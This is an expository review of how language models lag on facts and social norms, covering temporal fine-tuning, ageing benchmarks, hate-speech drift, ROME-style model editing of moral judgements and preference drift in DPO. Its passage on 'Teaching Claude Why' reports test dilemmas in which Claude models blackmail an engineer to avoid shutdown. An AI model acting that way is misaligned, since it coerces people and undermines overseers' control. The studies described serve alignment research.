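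*Chronologic* proposes an experiment to test the link between dates and norms. Researchers would take a piece of advice from a 1910 book on good conduct, vary the year, country and kind of writing that the prompt gives as its source, and measure the probability a model assigns to the advice in each case. A model that had learned when the norm was current would assign the advice a lower probability for years outside that period. Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet. The best candidate on their measure of probabilities was a small model trained only on text from before 1931, so it could not show how manners have changed since then.

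## Training on newer answers and newer text

Developers can train a model on the answers that were right in a chosen year instead of giving it a date. This works moderately well for facts. For tasks that depend on how people judge or express things, researchers have also tried training on newer text without answers, but this has usually helped much less than training on newer examples with answers.

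### Moving a model to a later year

A pre-trained model may have seen the right answer for every year and still give one from the wrong year. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20,148 questions, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League. The answers came from Wikipedia tables that had a column of dates and covered every year from 2010 to 2023. GPT-4 wrote a question about a column without mentioning a year, and a program extracted each answer with its start and end year. Every question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found that 185 were correct.

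Researchers scored each model's answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer for a given year. Llama 2, whose training text ran to September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. The researchers suspect that too little text about the latest years existed when Meta collected its data.

They then tried three ways to make the model answer as of 2022. The simplest was a prompt that included "as of year 2022" and five sample questions with their 2022 answers. The second was to fine-tune the model on 2022 answers without mentioning any date, whereas Dhingra and colleagues trained on text labelled by year. The third, adaptive fine-tuning, allowed for questions whose 2022 answers the model could not produce. For each training question, a program worked backwards from 2022 to the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained the model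 to name that year and give that answer.

Fine-tuning a model on answers it has not seen before may lead it to make things up. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues had the model answer each training question ten times and compared its answers with the correct one. They kept the 5,000 questions, out of about 10,000, on which its answers were closest to correct.

| Version of Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Score against 2022 answers | Score against whichever year fits best |
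|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, but from a low base. The fine-tuned model's score doubled when any year's answer counted, instead of only the 2022 answer, so many of its answers were probably still out of date. Prompting worked almost as well, but somebody has to write the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model gave more recent answers to questions that mentioned no year.

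The gain seems to come mostly from knowledge the model already had. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the model did not improve more on test questions that resembled the training ones. On a smaller Llama 2, training on questions chosen by what the model knew raised the 2022 score from 13.0 to 20.5, only slightly more than the 19.5 reached with 5,000 random questions.

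Two smaller results from the study may matter more for norms. Prompts with sample answers from 2022 worked equally well with or without the year, so a model can pick up a period from a few examples. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a well-known question set not designed to teach a date, its answers moved towards 2017. They think this is because the set was built from information current around then. Example answers about manners might likewise reflect the period in which they were written, although the study tested only facts.

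### Facts lag too

Models are not fully up to date on facts either. In *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was the best of 15 models but missed about a quarter of dated facts, even when the question gave the whole period in which the answer was true. The models averaged 80 out of 100 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on other organisations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources rarely give dates for things like staff changes and player transfers. In *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the same facts year by year and found that they generally did worse on the most recent years.

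Some of a model's answers were already out of date before its training cutoff. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama 2 model who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, and it named Thomas Tuchel. He had left in December 2020, nearly two years before the model's cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of news can become sparse well before its stated cutoff.

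Models can get both facts and norms wrong by mixing up material from different periods, but the two kinds of error differ in how easily a developer can correct them.

### What factual updating assumes

Zhao and colleagues' method requires a dated record of answers, an accepted answer for each year, and a model that has already learned the newer answer. Norms only partly meet each condition.

Even for facts, compiling a dated record takes some care. Elbadry and colleagues used only four kinds of fact (heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners), partly because the records give exact days, and they left out questions about any gap between two holders. Zhao and colleagues list the difficulty of determining exact dates of change as one limitation of their study.

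For norms, the nearest thing to such a record is a repeated survey. Its date shows when people were interviewed, but the norm may have changed at any time since the previous survey. Surveys also cover few norms. Gallup's list and Saha and colleagues' collection together hold only a few hundred questions, many of them not about norms, whereas a program could extract thousands of factual questions from Wikipedia.

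Without a dated record, outdated answers are also hard to detect. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity and flag facts that had changed since the model was trained. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the classifier gave the changed one a higher score 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Standard measures of a model's uncertainty did little better than guessing. But the classifier learned from examples already labeled as changed or unchanged in a database, and no such database exists for norms.

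Some collections would not count norms among the things that change. Park and colleagues class common sense with mathematics as knowledge that stays constant. That is reasonable for the claim that water is wet, but people would also call it common sense not to ask a job applicant about her plans to have children, a question many employers once thought normal.

Requiring an accepted answer for each year causes a different problem. Some of Zhao and colleagues' questions have several correct answers, such as the two drivers in a Formula One team, and a model gets credit for naming either one. If the same rule were applied to a disputed norm, a model would get credit for any opinion that someone holds.

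Training does not require a single answer. Suppose 71% of people find something acceptable and a developer trains on 71 examples that answer "acceptable" and 29 that answer "wrong". If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of p, the average training penalty is −(0.71 ln p + 0.29 ln(1 − p)), which is lowest when p is 0.71, so the model would learn the split in opinion. But if it then drew its answers from that distribution, about 71 of every 100 users would be told that the behaviour is fine and the rest that it is wrong. This would reproduce public opinion without giving any of them useful advice. The developer still has to decide how divided opinion should affect a single reply.

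It is also hard to tell whether a model has already learned the newer norm. The check with ten answers works for the Europa League because a model is unlikely to produce the right club by accident. But the question of whether divorce is acceptable has only two main answers, and any model trained on a wide range of text can produce both. The check would therefore pass almost every question of this kind without showing what the model has learned about current norms.

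Saha and colleagues found that models predict similar opinions for different years. The models may lack the newer norm, or they may contain it but not use it, as Llama 2 did with many of the 2022 facts before fine-tuning. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a model on this year's survey results for some norms and test it on others.

A cheaper experiment would be to fine-tune a model on current facts and see whether its advice about manners also becomes more current. There is some reason to doubt it would. When van Adrichem and colleagues changed every year mentioned in a fine-tuning set, the year stated by the small model they trained changed, but the year implied by its verb tenses mostly did not. But they changed only the numbers in the text, whereas Zhao and colleagues taught the model the answers that were correct in a particular year.

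### Newer text or newer labels

Good dated answers about norms are scarce, so a developer would hope that newer text is enough, since it is easy to get and presumably reflects today's norms. Researchers have tested a similar hope on classification, in which a model learns to sort texts into categories from examples labelled with the right category. They can update such a model by pre-training it further on recent unlabelled text, by fine-tuning it on recent labelled examples, or both.

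*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) tested whether newer text helps the model BERT identify which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from. The comments dated from March 2017 to February 2020. The study also trained BERT on a million unlabelled comments from news forums, either all from the test month or spread over the three years. The test-month comments made BERT about 1% better at predicting hidden words in that month's political comments, but made no clear difference to its classification score, which was 46.1 out of 100 with them and 46.0 without.

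Labels from the test month did help. When the researchers replaced 20,000 labelled comments from the whole period with 20,000 from that month, the score rose about 5%, from 43.2 to 45.4 for a version of BERT without the extra news comments.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert then looked at which words BERT had become better at predicting. Names made up 5% of the hidden words but accounted for 37% of the improvement. The largest gains were on names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh's in the month the Senate confirmed him to the Supreme Court. Such names rarely identify a forum, because every forum discusses the same news. When President Trump dismissed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for him and a user of another insulted him, so knowing that Tillerson was in the news would not help a model tell the forums apart.

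A model trained on newer text could easily learn that people are arguing about norms, such as those on remote work or surnames after marriage, without learning which behaviour they now accept.

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight tasks over longer periods with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The table shows two of them, identifying the party of the politician who wrote a tweet and classifying a term in a scientific abstract by type. All scores are out of 100 and come from the later period.

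| Training | Party, tested on 2020 | Scientific terms, tested on 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Older labels only | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Older labels and older text | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Older labels and newer text | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Newer labels only | 78.0 | 72.5 |

On the science task, extra scientific text helped GPT-2 a great deal, but the text's age hardly mattered. On the party task, newer text added 2.4 points and newer labels added 29.6.

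The party result probably overstates how much political language changed. Republicans wrote more than twice as many of the tweets as Democrats in 2015, and by 2020 the proportions had reversed. A model trained on the 2015 labels would therefore tend to predict "Republican" too often on later tweets, and part of what a model learned from the newer labels was that more of the tweets came from Democrats.

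The model trained on 2020 labels did worse on older tweets, scoring 45.8 on those from 2015, compared with 91.4 for the model trained on 2015 labels. Luu and colleagues expect that training on data from several periods together would work well, but they did not test this. An assistant that replaced old norms entirely might similarly misread a question about why a grandmother gave up her job when she married.

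These experiments are only indirect evidence about norms. The labels in the two main tasks are matters of fact, such as which party a tweet's author belongs to, and don't depend on opinion. The models are also tiny by current standards, and three to five years is a short time for most norms to change. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer text to help more over decades, when slow cultural shifts add to changes in the news. Still, the studies give developers good reason not to assume that a model's judgments reflect recent norms just because it predicts recent text better.

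### Hate speech and tests that go out of date

Detecting hate speech is closer to applying a norm, because people have to decide whether a post is hateful. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) compared five tasks on Twitter posts. Models trained without labels from the test period lost 4.5 points on hate speech, more than on any other task, and lost nothing on judging whether a post was positive or negative. Training on newer unlabelled text again brought no consistent benefit, but this was tested only on the tasks involving topics and names.

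The 4.5 points do not measure the effect of a changing norm. The older hate speech posts ended on 3 March 2015 and the test posts came from the following eleven days, which is too short a time for norms to change. The collection's builders had searched for posts about particular events, so the subjects changed quickly. The older posts also included a smaller share of hateful ones, and the loss shrank when Ushio and Camacho-Collados evened out that share.

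*Hatevolution* covers a longer period, testing 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It reports that most became worse at detecting hateful posts over those years and better at recognising harmless ones. For example, mT0-large's score fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. The study suggests that models rely on older meanings of words, such as "gammon", which used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult in Britain.

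But the scores would change in the same way if hateful posts had become rarer. The score for hateful posts combines the share of them that a model flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the flagged posts are mistakes, so the score falls even if the model is as good as before.

The published scores allow a check of this. One model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labeled every post harmless. A model that does this scores 2p/(1 + p) on harmless posts, where p is their share of the total. FLAN-T5-small's scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 therefore imply that the harmless share rose from about 50% to 71%. Based on those shares, mT0-large found about 49% of the hateful posts and correctly labeled about 56% of the harmless ones in both years, so its ability hardly changed. GPT-4o found about 81% of the hateful posts in both years,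 but it wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless ones in 2017 and 36% in 2022.

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that differed in one word, with an ordinary word in one sentence and a recent coinage with the same meaning in the other. The verdict should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed it in 9% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. These errors reflect difficulty with new vocabulary, since the standard for what counts as hateful was the same in both sentences.

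Neither experiment could have detected a change in that standard, because each post had only one label. If people found a post harmless in 2017 but hateful in 2022, the data would contain only one of those judgements. Luu and colleagues mention that labels about social norms may depend on when people gave them, but they did not study this either.

An old test of facts has the same weakness, but it is easy to fix. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023. Among the questions whose answers can change, 24% to 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. One test still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and would have been marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test.

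Jiang and colleagues found the new answers with an automatic web search. The search was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked, so the percentages are approximate, but anyone can correct the remaining errors by looking up the answers. Updating a hate speech test, by contrast, requires showing the posts to people again.

Developers may not notice when that becomes necessary. *Hatevolution* also compared the 20 models' rankings on four undated hate speech tests with their rankings on the dated posts. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse, and none was clearly different from zero. A good score on an old test is therefore little assurance about newer posts, though with so few models, these results don't show that the best performers on undated tests do worse on dated posts.

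### What a collection of dated norms would have to contain

A norm needs a longer entry than a fact does. The next table compares the kind of entry Elbadry and colleagues use with a possible equivalent for a norm.

| Part of the entry | Dated fact | Dated norm |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain? | Is it acceptable to decline a colleague's wedding invitation without giving a reason? |
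| Whose answer counts | Anyone with access to the record | A named group, such as adults in Canada |
| Date | Start and end of the term | Date of each round of interviews |
| Answer | One name | Share who chose each answer, and how many people took part |
| Other beliefs | None | What respondents think others do and expect |

The last row is there because, on Bicchieri's definition, opinions alone do not make a norm.

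Each entry would also need two dates, one for when somebody wrote the situation down and one for when people judged it. A developer could then ask people today to judge both old and new situations, and compare their answers on the old ones with the original answers. If the answers differ, the standard has probably changed. If they agree but a model does worse on the new situations, new words or subjects are the more likely cause. The hate speech studies could not separate these two causes.

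A developer needs more answers per situation to test a model than to train it. Testing a model on one norm about as precisely as a Gallup item measures it would take around 750 respondents, so a test with 200 situations would need 150,000 answers for a single country and year. Training can tolerate more noise because errors on single questions tend to cancel out over thousands of them. With 20 respondents per situation, the margin of error on each would be about 22 points, but 5,000 situations, as many as Zhao and colleagues used, would take only 100,000 answers. The training and test situations should also concern different norms, or a good test score might show only that the model had memorised the survey.

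Such a collection could begin only now, because nobody can go back and ask a sample of people from 2005 about a situation that surveys didn't cover then. For earlier years, developers have only the answers to questions that pollsters happened to ask. By contrast, a program can use records made in 2005 or later to work out who coached a club that year.

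## Editing a single fact and editing a moral judgement

Retraining a model on thousands of current answers is a lot of work when only one answer has changed. Model editing is meant to replace a single outdated association and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers developed it for facts, but a few have since tried it on moral judgements, where it is less clear how much else should change with the edit.

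### How ROME changes one fact

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates the usual tests of success with the president of Mexico. An edit is reliable if the model now answers "Claudia Sheinbaum", general if it gives the same answer to a reworded question, and local if the model's unrelated knowledge stays the same.

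The best-known editing method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, retrieves a fact. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored the original values one place at a time. Restoring a single middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This suggests that the model retrieves facts about a subject around there.

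ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in a middle layer. The matrix turns an input k, which represents the subject, into an output Wk, which later layers use to retrieve the subject's properties. ROME calculates the input k* for the chosen subject and searches for an output v* that makes the model name the new object. It then adjusts W so that k* produces v*. This changes the output for any input k by s(v* − Wk*), where s measures how closely k resembles k*. The value of s is k*ᵀC⁻¹k divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, where C describes how inputs to the layer usually vary. It is 1 for the chosen subject and should be close to 0 for an unrelated one, so changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle should hardly affect what it says about the Eiffel Tower.

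Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose old answer was still right, it assigned the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements reduced that figure to 40.4%.

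### Edits to facts that had really changed

Later tests were much less favourable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that a small Llama 2 model had got wrong. The edited model then answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, and 58.5% with ROME, although the usual tests gave success rates of about 96%. Those tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it wrote and stopped it at the right length, which hid errors that a user would see. After 1,000 successive edits to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

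In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) edited real outdated facts in four models, such as who governs a country or which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. Each model had 41 to 60 such facts to correct. On a score that combines results on the original question and on rewordings of it, ROME scored 0% to 17%, depending on the model. MEMIT, a later version of ROME designed to edit many facts at once, scored 0% to 83%. Supplying the new fact in the prompt scored 18% to 97%, but someone has to provide the right fact with every question.

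ROME's low scores partly result from its design. Meng and colleagues built it to edit one fact at a time, and Mousavi and colleagues found that it got worse as they added edits. The models in both studies are also all small and old. Even so, weight editing is far from a routine way to keep facts current, so any weakness on moral judgements adds to a considerable weakness on facts.

### Twelve hundred moral edits

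*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapted the method to moral judgements. Each edit has an action, a verb and a judgement in place of a subject, a relation and an object. One edit changes "Cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty" to "Cheating on an exam illustrates creativity".

They used GPT-4 to write the edits. For each of four ethical theories, it listed 30 broad actions and about ten specific variations on each, giving 300 specific edits per theory and 1,200 in all. The theories base moral judgements on rules (deontology), consequences for everyone's well-being (utilitarianism), the character an action shows (virtue ethics) or how well it serves caring relationships (care ethics). For each edit, GPT-4 also wrote ten rewordings of the action and ten of the verb. For example, "Stealing from a store is seen as" could become "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as" or "Stealing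 from a store is viewed as".

Ripa and Davies tested five methods on GPT-2 XL. Plain fine-tuning adjusted one layer. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, trained small additional matrices and left the original weights unchanged. ROME edited judgements the same way it edits facts, with the action as the subject. SERAC stored edits in a separate memory and used a second model to answer any question that seemed to fall under one of them. IKE put examples of the edit in the prompt. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model produced the new judgement.

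| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Relation reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Nearly every ROME edit worked with the original prompt, but most failed when the prompt described the same action in other words. The results were similar for all four theories. They were also similar when Ripa and Davies used MEMIT to make all 300 edits for a theory at once, with average scores of 0.93, 0.26 and 0.80.

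### Why a reworded action defeats ROME

ROME's gap between 0.27 and 0.79 comes partly from its method, which ties an edit to the input k* that the chosen words produce. If a rewording produces an input for which s is only 0.3, the layer's output changes by 30% of the intended amount, which may be too little to change the answer. Rewording the verb leaves the action's words in place, so s stays close to 1.

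This problem rarely comes up with facts because a reworded question about Pierre Curie normally still contains his name. The 0.79 is therefore the better figure to compare with ROME's 96.4% on facts. Even that comparison is rough, because Meng and colleagues required only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, while Ripa and Davies required it to be the model's top prediction. The results don't show that a moral edit is inherently harder to generalise than a factual one.

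IKE's results support this explanation, because it did worse when the relation changed than when the action did. Model size also matters. In a smaller check on the broad actions, ROME's edits carried over to reworded actions in 47% of cases on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 30% on GPT-2 XL, while the scores for reworded relations were about the same on both models.

This weakness is built in, but it is still serious for norms. Most people and offices have one or two names, but there are countless ways to describe turning down an invitation. An editor who had to anticipate all of them would be doing something close to fine-tuning.

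Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's better results could mean that moral reasoning is spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are. Their study can't establish this, because they edited no facts for comparison.

The edits also don't correspond to any real change in norms. Ripa and Davies chose unusual judgements to make the task hard, and no society has come to regard cheating in exams as creative. A real change might be easier to edit in, because the training text would already include writing by people who hold the newer view. Many of the new judgements also don't contradict the old ones, since a cheat can be both dishonest and creative. For care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL gave the old and new words similar probabilities before any editing, so the edits had little existing preference to reverse.

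The tests also cover only sentence completion. They measure how a model judges an action named in the prompt, so an edited model might still give its old advice to someone who describes a situation without asking for a judgement.

### Neighbouring cases

For each edit, CounterMoral also includes ten neighbouring actions whose judgement should stay the same. One edit changes the judgement of "stealing from a store" from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". The neighbouring actions include embezzling company funds, evading taxes and illegally downloading copyrighted material, which the model should still treat as criminal. The five methods scored almost perfectly, with average changes in probability below 0.003. Ripa and Davies call this test limited. A small model may also give a phrase like "criminal activity" such a low probability before the edit that it could hardly fall further.

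A more basic problem is that a perfect score on the test may be the wrong goal. Suppose people had come to see shoplifting as protest. They would probably have changed their minds about illegal downloading too, though perhaps not about embezzlement. A model that changed only its judgement of shoplifting would pass the test but misrepresent what those people think.

An edit to one fact should usually leave related facts unchanged. For example, the change of chancellor in Germany had no effect on who governed France. Norms, however, often change together. In Gallup's poll, acceptance of gay relationships, sex between unmarried people, having a baby outside marriage and divorce rose until 2022 and has fallen since. Editing a model on only one of these issues would have left it out of date on the other three.

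But acceptance of affairs hardly changed, so an edit that spread to every judgement about sex and marriage would also have been wrong. You can't tell from the topic alone which judgements should change together.

One could object that changing a fact has consequences too. When the chancellor changes, for example, the chancellor's party may also change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how someone who learns one new thing should adjust their other beliefs. Often the consequences are only probable. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. In the paper's experiments on models trained on artificial data, where the correct adjustments could be calculated exactly, edits carried over poorly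 to related beliefs.

The objection shows that the difference between editing a fact and editing a norm is one of degree. Some norms, such as whether to shake hands, may also change almost alone. But a developer can deduce many consequences of a factual edit and check them against a record, while tracing the consequences of a changed norm requires evidence of what people went on to accept. A good test would need some related norms that changed with the edited one and others that did not, just as attitudes to affairs did not change with attitudes to divorce.

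The size of the change is also a problem. ROME searches for the output that makes the new answer as probable as possible, and in Meng and colleagues' tests the new answer ended up 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on average. Acceptance of gay relationships rose by only 8 points between 2015 and 2022. Using ROME to update a model for that change would replace divided opinion with near-unanimity. An editor could aim for a chosen probability instead, but Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express uncertainty both in words and in its next-word probabilities, and it isn't clear which an edit should change.

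### Edits that spread without control

Moral edits can spread further than CounterMoral's scores suggest. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited the ethical behaviour of agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks. Using 1,001 moral scenarios, they changed either the agent's choice in a scenario or its judgement of an action. Editing the weights generally worked in the chosen case, but a single edit could also make the agent give the morally right answer more or less often in other scenarios, depending on the edit.

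Huang and colleagues counted right answers, whereas Ripa and Davies compared small probabilities. Still, the wider effect is a reason for caution. Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged on every other input, so by their definition the spread is a side effect. A norm update needs the right group of related judgements to move together, and an overall rise or fall in moral accuracy doesn't show that this happened. A developer who corrected one outdated custom could unintentionally change the model's judgement on something unrelated.

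### Teaching the reasons

If a narrow edit carries over too little or unpredictably, a developer can instead train on text that describes the change from many angles. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared these approaches on false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The tests included tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A recent weight-editing method mostly failed to change these answers, much as van Adrichem and colleagues could edit the year a model stated without moving the year its verb tenses implied. Fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents written as if the fact were true often did change the answers, and the variety of the documents was an important reason. Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradicted basic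 knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

Anthropic has used similar documents to change how its Claude models behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested models on fictional dilemmas in which they could pursue a goal by doing wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

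Training on a very different set of examples generalized more broadly. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant explains what it recommends and why. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the original test, but it did as well on that test and gave the best overall result on an audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

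Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But the model did not fully adopt the new values as its own. It gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

These results are encouraging for norms because related cases changed without anyone listing them. But the experiments taught principles that Anthropic had already written down, and nobody writes an official text for a shifting norm. They also didn't replace an older norm with a newer one, since blackmail was as wrong when people wrote the training text as it is now.

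A model that learns the reasons for a norm can also apply them too broadly. Frank Newport attributes the change in American norms to a growing belief in personal choice. A model trained on that explanation might become more accepting of affairs, unless the documents also explained why affairs are different. Other norms have few reasons to teach. If people follow a table manner mainly because others do, knowing that may not help a model learn other table manners.

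Researchers could test this directly with Gallup's list. They could train one copy of a model on documents explaining why more Americans came to accept divorce, and edit the judgement about divorce in another copy. They could then ask both copies about having a baby outside marriage, where the answer should change, and about affairs, where it should not. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

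## Training on human judgements that change over time

A developer has to know which norm has changed before editing a judgement or writing documents about it. Preference data might avoid this requirement, because people who compare a model's answers apply their current norms even if nobody has listed them. But developers may collect such data over years, and people can change their minds in that time about which answer is better. The usual training methods ignore the date of each choice, so they can't account for this change, known as preference drift.

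### Why a changed judgement looks like a mistake

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the model makes it than a reference copy does. As with a reward model, the gap between two scores gives the probability, p, that a person prefers the first answer. For each recorded choice, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of that choice.

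Suppose a new father asks whether to take paternity leave. Four years ago, 80 people compared two replies and all preferred A, which warns that his boss may think less of him. This year, 20 people compared the same replies and all preferred B, which treats the leave as routine. If p is the probability the model assigns to a person preferring A, the total penalty, −(80 ln p + 20 ln(1 − p)), is lowest when p is 0.8, so the model learns that four in five people prefer A. It would have learned the same thing if all 100 people had preferred A but 20 had clicked the wrong button. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) write in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that, to such methods, changes in preference "appear as label noise".

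### Discounting by age

Son and colleagues let an answer's score depend on the date. The model should learn today's scores, but few judgements are from today, so the researchers keep older judgements and give them less weight. They multiply each judgement's penalty by a discount between 0 and 1 raised to the judgement's age. An old judgement pushes the model in the same direction as before, but less strongly. With a discount of 1, the method would be ordinary DPO.

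At a yearly discount of 0.9, a four-year-old judgement keeps 66% of its weight (0.9⁴), and at 0.5 it keeps 6%. In the paternity example, a discount of 0.9 makes the 80 older choices count as about 52, and p falls only to 0.72. A discount of 0.5 makes them count as 5, and p falls to 0.20. The same records therefore support opposite advice depending on the discount the developer chooses.

A low discount keeps the model current but leaves it with less evidence. The next table is for a hypothetical norm that people judge 100 times a year for several decades. It covers two speeds of change, which are roughly those of American attitudes to gay relationships (until 2022) and to affairs.

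| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the judgements, by weight | 9 years | 1 year |
| Error from lag, if the norm moves 1.5 points a year | 13.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Error from lag, if the norm moves 0.1 points a year | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Margin of error from chance | 2 points | 6 points |

No single discount suits every norm. If a norm changes within two years, a discount of 0.9 adapts far too slowly, because newer judgements take seven years to outweigh the older ones. A discount of 0.5 discards good evidence when a norm lasts forty years, since weighting all forty years equally would cut the margin of error from about 6 points to 1.5.

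Son and colleagues derive a formula for the discount in which the amount taken off at each step grows with the square root of the total drift. A norm would therefore have to drift 25 times as much to justify a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9. But a developer has to know the total drift in advance to use the formula. Repeated surveys could provide rough estimates of drift for some topics, and the developer could then discount each topic at its own rate. This would still not settle how to discount replies that involve several norms at once.

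### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues had no real examples of judgements changing over time, so they simulated the drift. They trained a small Llama 2 model on data spread over 100 time steps, then tested it on unseen pairs of answers. They measured how often it scored the currently preferred answer higher, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time.

One test used survey answers from different countries, with preferences that shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting scored above 60%, and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped, much as naming a year hardly helped models predict survey answers.

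Another test replaced the people with two reward models, one labelling the earlier pairs and the other the later ones. Discounting led by up to 20 points when the switch came late and the two models disagreed on nearly every pair. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting made no real difference. In a third test, the labels shifted from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones, and discounting led by more than 10 points when the shift was gradual.

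These results show that the method works on large changes, but most real norms change less. The survey test used only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points, and American acceptance of gay relationships took about fifteen years to change that much. The other two tests used public collections, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly express nearly the same values. For sudden shifts in the third test, Son and colleagues also calculated the discount from the date of the change, and a developer would seldom know that date.

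However, discounting seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. It matched ordinary DPO on data with no drift. In a simpler simulation, any discount from 0.5 to 0.97 per step kept accuracy above 80%, but preferences there stopped changing in the last third of the period, which left plenty of consistent recent data.

### Telling drift from inconsistency

Real people also contradict themselves when no norm has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and every session included the same six comparisons twice. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when the considerations were finely balanced.

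Two weeks is too short for a norm about transplants to change much, so one person's changed answer is weak evidence of drift. The change may still be more than carelessness, because many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Discounting answers by age favours the later ones in either case. Keswani and colleagues argue that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

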